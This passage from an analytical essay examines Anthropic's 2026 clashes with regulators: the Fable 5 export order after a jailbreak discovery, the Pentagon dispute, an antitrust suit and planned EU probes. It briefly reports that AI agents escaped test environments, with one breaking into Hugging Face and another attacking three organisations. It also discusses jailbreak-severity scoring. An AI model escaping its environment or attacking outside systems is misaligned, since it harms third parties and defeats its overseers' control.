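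This argument is about marginal risk. Anthropic was judging its own product, but if its results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took little away from attackers. The argument wouldn't address officials' reported suspicion that a China-linked group had also gained access. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), which cites the news site Semafor for that report, calls it puzzling because Anthropic hadn't mentioned it. Kessler said only that the government had made its own assessment of the risks.

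Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. About 100 security specialists signed within three days, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signatories by 16 June. The signatories argued that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Several run security companies, so they have a commercial interest in these tools but also know how defenders use them.

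On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. It cited the order as evidence that customers can't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web. Zhipu had a point, because neither the company nor the US government can switch off a downloaded copy of the model. The order helped Zhipu promote a model that later refused none of the hacking tasks in SaferAI's tests.

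### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to powerful new models, warn them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and supply computing power for government research. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce".

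Anthropic's control over its model made the order effective, but it also gave the company a way to end the dispute.

### Informal control over Mythos

The White House had already restricted an Anthropic model that spring without a formal order. Anthropic was offering Mythos Preview to roughly 50 companies and wanted to expand to 120. The White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the new customers and the government, which the company denied.

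Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* says that the White House had no specific authority to block the expansion and had not defined how much danger would lead it to act. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but it already had a poor relationship with the administration. Former White House adviser Dean Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

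In June, officials blocked Anthropic's models without the more predictable legal process the company had wanted. In an essay published days before the order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated its support for a legal blocking power in its statement on the order and included one in its later draft bill.

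### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began with limits the company placed on its own product, Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) says the company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 that prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

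The department later demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. The company refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) attributes the refusal to Anthropic's view that Claude isn't safe for autonomous warfare and that the law on mass surveillance is out of date. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply chain risk.

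On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the label doesn't stop defence contractors from using Claude in work for other customers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two legal powers to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent military uses the company opposed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says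 US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Developers of closed models commonly say their products are safer because the developer can correct and restrict them. The ruling treats that control as a security risk, and a customer may not want its supplier to have it. Anthropic replied that it can't access, alter or shut down Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Pentagon then said it was worried about changes to future versions. American officials have the same worry about Chinese open-weight models, so publishing Claude's weights wouldn't have resolved the Pentagon's concern.

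On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The court had apparently not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

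The Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic's Claude. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to ending its classified use of the company's models. OpenAI, xAI and Google have agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for any lawful purpose. In the spring, some officials were phasing Claude out while others were trying to give federal agencies access to Mythos.

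### A lawsuit over slowing down

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders broke competition law by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Competitors who secretly agree to delay better products hurt customers in much the same way as competitors who agree to raise prices. But public support for a slowdown doesn't prove that the companies agreed to one, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules. The subscribers would therefore need evidence of private coordination. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law to let companies discuss safety. The subscribers might argue that this request shows the companies knew such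 talks were risky. Anthropic could reply that a company that had already made a secret deal would be unlikely to draw attention to the subject.

The case shows that even a sincere safety claim can create legal risk for a company. A company may lose customers if it slows down alone, but it may be sued if it persuades its competitors to slow down too.

### The planned European investigations

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could begin in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. The Commission wants to know whether any organisations in the EU were affected, but says it has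 so far only asked for information and is assessing the companies' replies.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and both escapes happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the companies could still be responsible for failing to assess the risks of internal research. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

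These investigations would be a response to security failures, not to the companies' warnings about AI, but they show that a reputation for safety hasn't prevented scrutiny. They could also make companies less willing to admit accidents, unless regulators are more lenient with companies that report accidents promptly than with those that hide them.

### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic's reputation also brought it influence. Anthropic works with the US government to run Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations access to its Mythos models, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 with safety limits* (2026). The programme helps defenders and gives Anthropic close relationships with important customers and officials. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was still available only to vetted partners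 in September. OpenAI offered a hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to selected defenders in the spring.

Vetted access is a real safety measure, but open developers can't offer it once they publish their weights. If governments come to expect it for the most capable models, closed developers will have an advantage. Closed developers will also benefit if governments expect companies to let officials test their filters before a release, as Anthropic has promised to do, because many open models have no filters outside the model itself.

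Trump signed a presidential order on AI security on 2 June. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the approach behind it. That work evidently didn't stop the Commerce Department, which considered the company's model dangerous, from issuing the export order on 12 June.

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. It proposes to score each technique on four points:

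- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone can find out about it.

Such a standard could have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. But the companies that write it will also be subject to it, so they have an interest in scores that don't lead to recalls.

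### Sincerity, strategy or general alarm

One explanation is that Anthropic believed its warnings and accepted the consequences. Accepting them is evidence of sincerity only if the company foresaw them. The Pentagon dispute meets this condition, because Hegseth had given Anthropic a deadline and the company refused terms that its competitors accepted. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from most customers and required Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. That rule lost Anthropic some goodwill, but it also reduced its customers' privacy.

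The June order is much weaker evidence, because Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected it. If Sacks's account is right, the company refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily when officials told it the model was dangerous. The refusal may have been a reasonable judgement about a small risk, but it wasn't a sacrifice for safety.

Another explanation is that Anthropic used warnings to attract attention and win influence over the rules, and that officials then used those warnings against it. Sacks had earlier accused the industry of using fear as a "regulatory capture strategy". A sceptic could also point out that Anthropic began selling a public version of a Mythos-level model less than three months after treating such a model as too disruptive for general use, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes. Anthropic says it had developed much stronger safeguards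 in the meantime.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found a large jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability, so the warnings were more than marketing. But accurate warnings can still serve a commercial strategy. The Pentagon dispute is hard to explain as commercial strategy, because Anthropic would have gained influence more easily by accepting the department's terms. Refusing may have helped it attract employees and customers who share its views, but it was a risky way to do so.

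A third explanation, that Mythos made officials worry about powerful models in general, fits the spring and summer restrictions better. In 2025 Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government examine their models early. In June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Anthropic's warnings probably contributed to this change, but officials also had their own evidence. National Security Agency staff who tested Mythos were reportedly impressed by how quickly it found security flaws.

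General alarm doesn't explain why the export order named only Anthropic's models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking ability. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The California judge's finding of retaliation makes it plausible that hostility towards Anthropic influenced other decisions, but the finding doesn't prove that hostility caused the June order, which came from a different department.

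The alarm also didn't lead officials to favour closed products. The administration left open-weight models out of its voluntary safety tests, so closed developers faced more government scrutiny than their open competitors. If closed developers were campaigning against open models, they would want the opposite.

### Applying the four questions

The table applies the four questions to the American decisions and to the benefits Anthropic sought. It leaves out the lawsuit and the European investigations, which have produced no decision yet.

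| Outcome | Did Anthropic ask for it? | Did the outcome match? | Would it have happened anyway? | Does it cost the public more than it protects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | It wanted a blocking power with a fair process | Only the blocking | Probably not without Amazon's report | Probably, unless Chinese access was a real danger |
| Limit on Mythos in spring | It wanted limited access, but for more companies | Partly | Possibly, given the model's abilities | Unclear |
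| Pentagon exclusion | No | No | Not without the contract dispute | Probably, if the California judge is right about the motive |
| Vetted access | Yes | Yes | Probably, since OpenAI also offers it | Probably not |
| Jailbreak standard | Yes | Not yet adopted | Unclear | Depends on how it treats open models |

Anthropic opposed the restrictions placed on it, so they aren't regulatory capture by Anthropic. A competitor could in principle have sought them, and Amazon, whose report led to the June order, also sells AI services. But Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and would have lost money if the order had seriously damaged the company, and reporting a security flaw isn't the same as asking for a ban.

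Of these outcomes, the jailbreak standard is the most likely to lead to regulatory capture. Its first test, which compares a technique with existing tools, is fair to both open and closed models. But Anthropic has promised to start responding to the most severe cases immediately, and it hopes this work will lead to legal requirements for all frontier developers. A closed developer can add a filter within days, as Anthropic did in June. If the law required the same response for every copy of a model, an open developer couldn't comply, even if its model added little to what attackers could already do.
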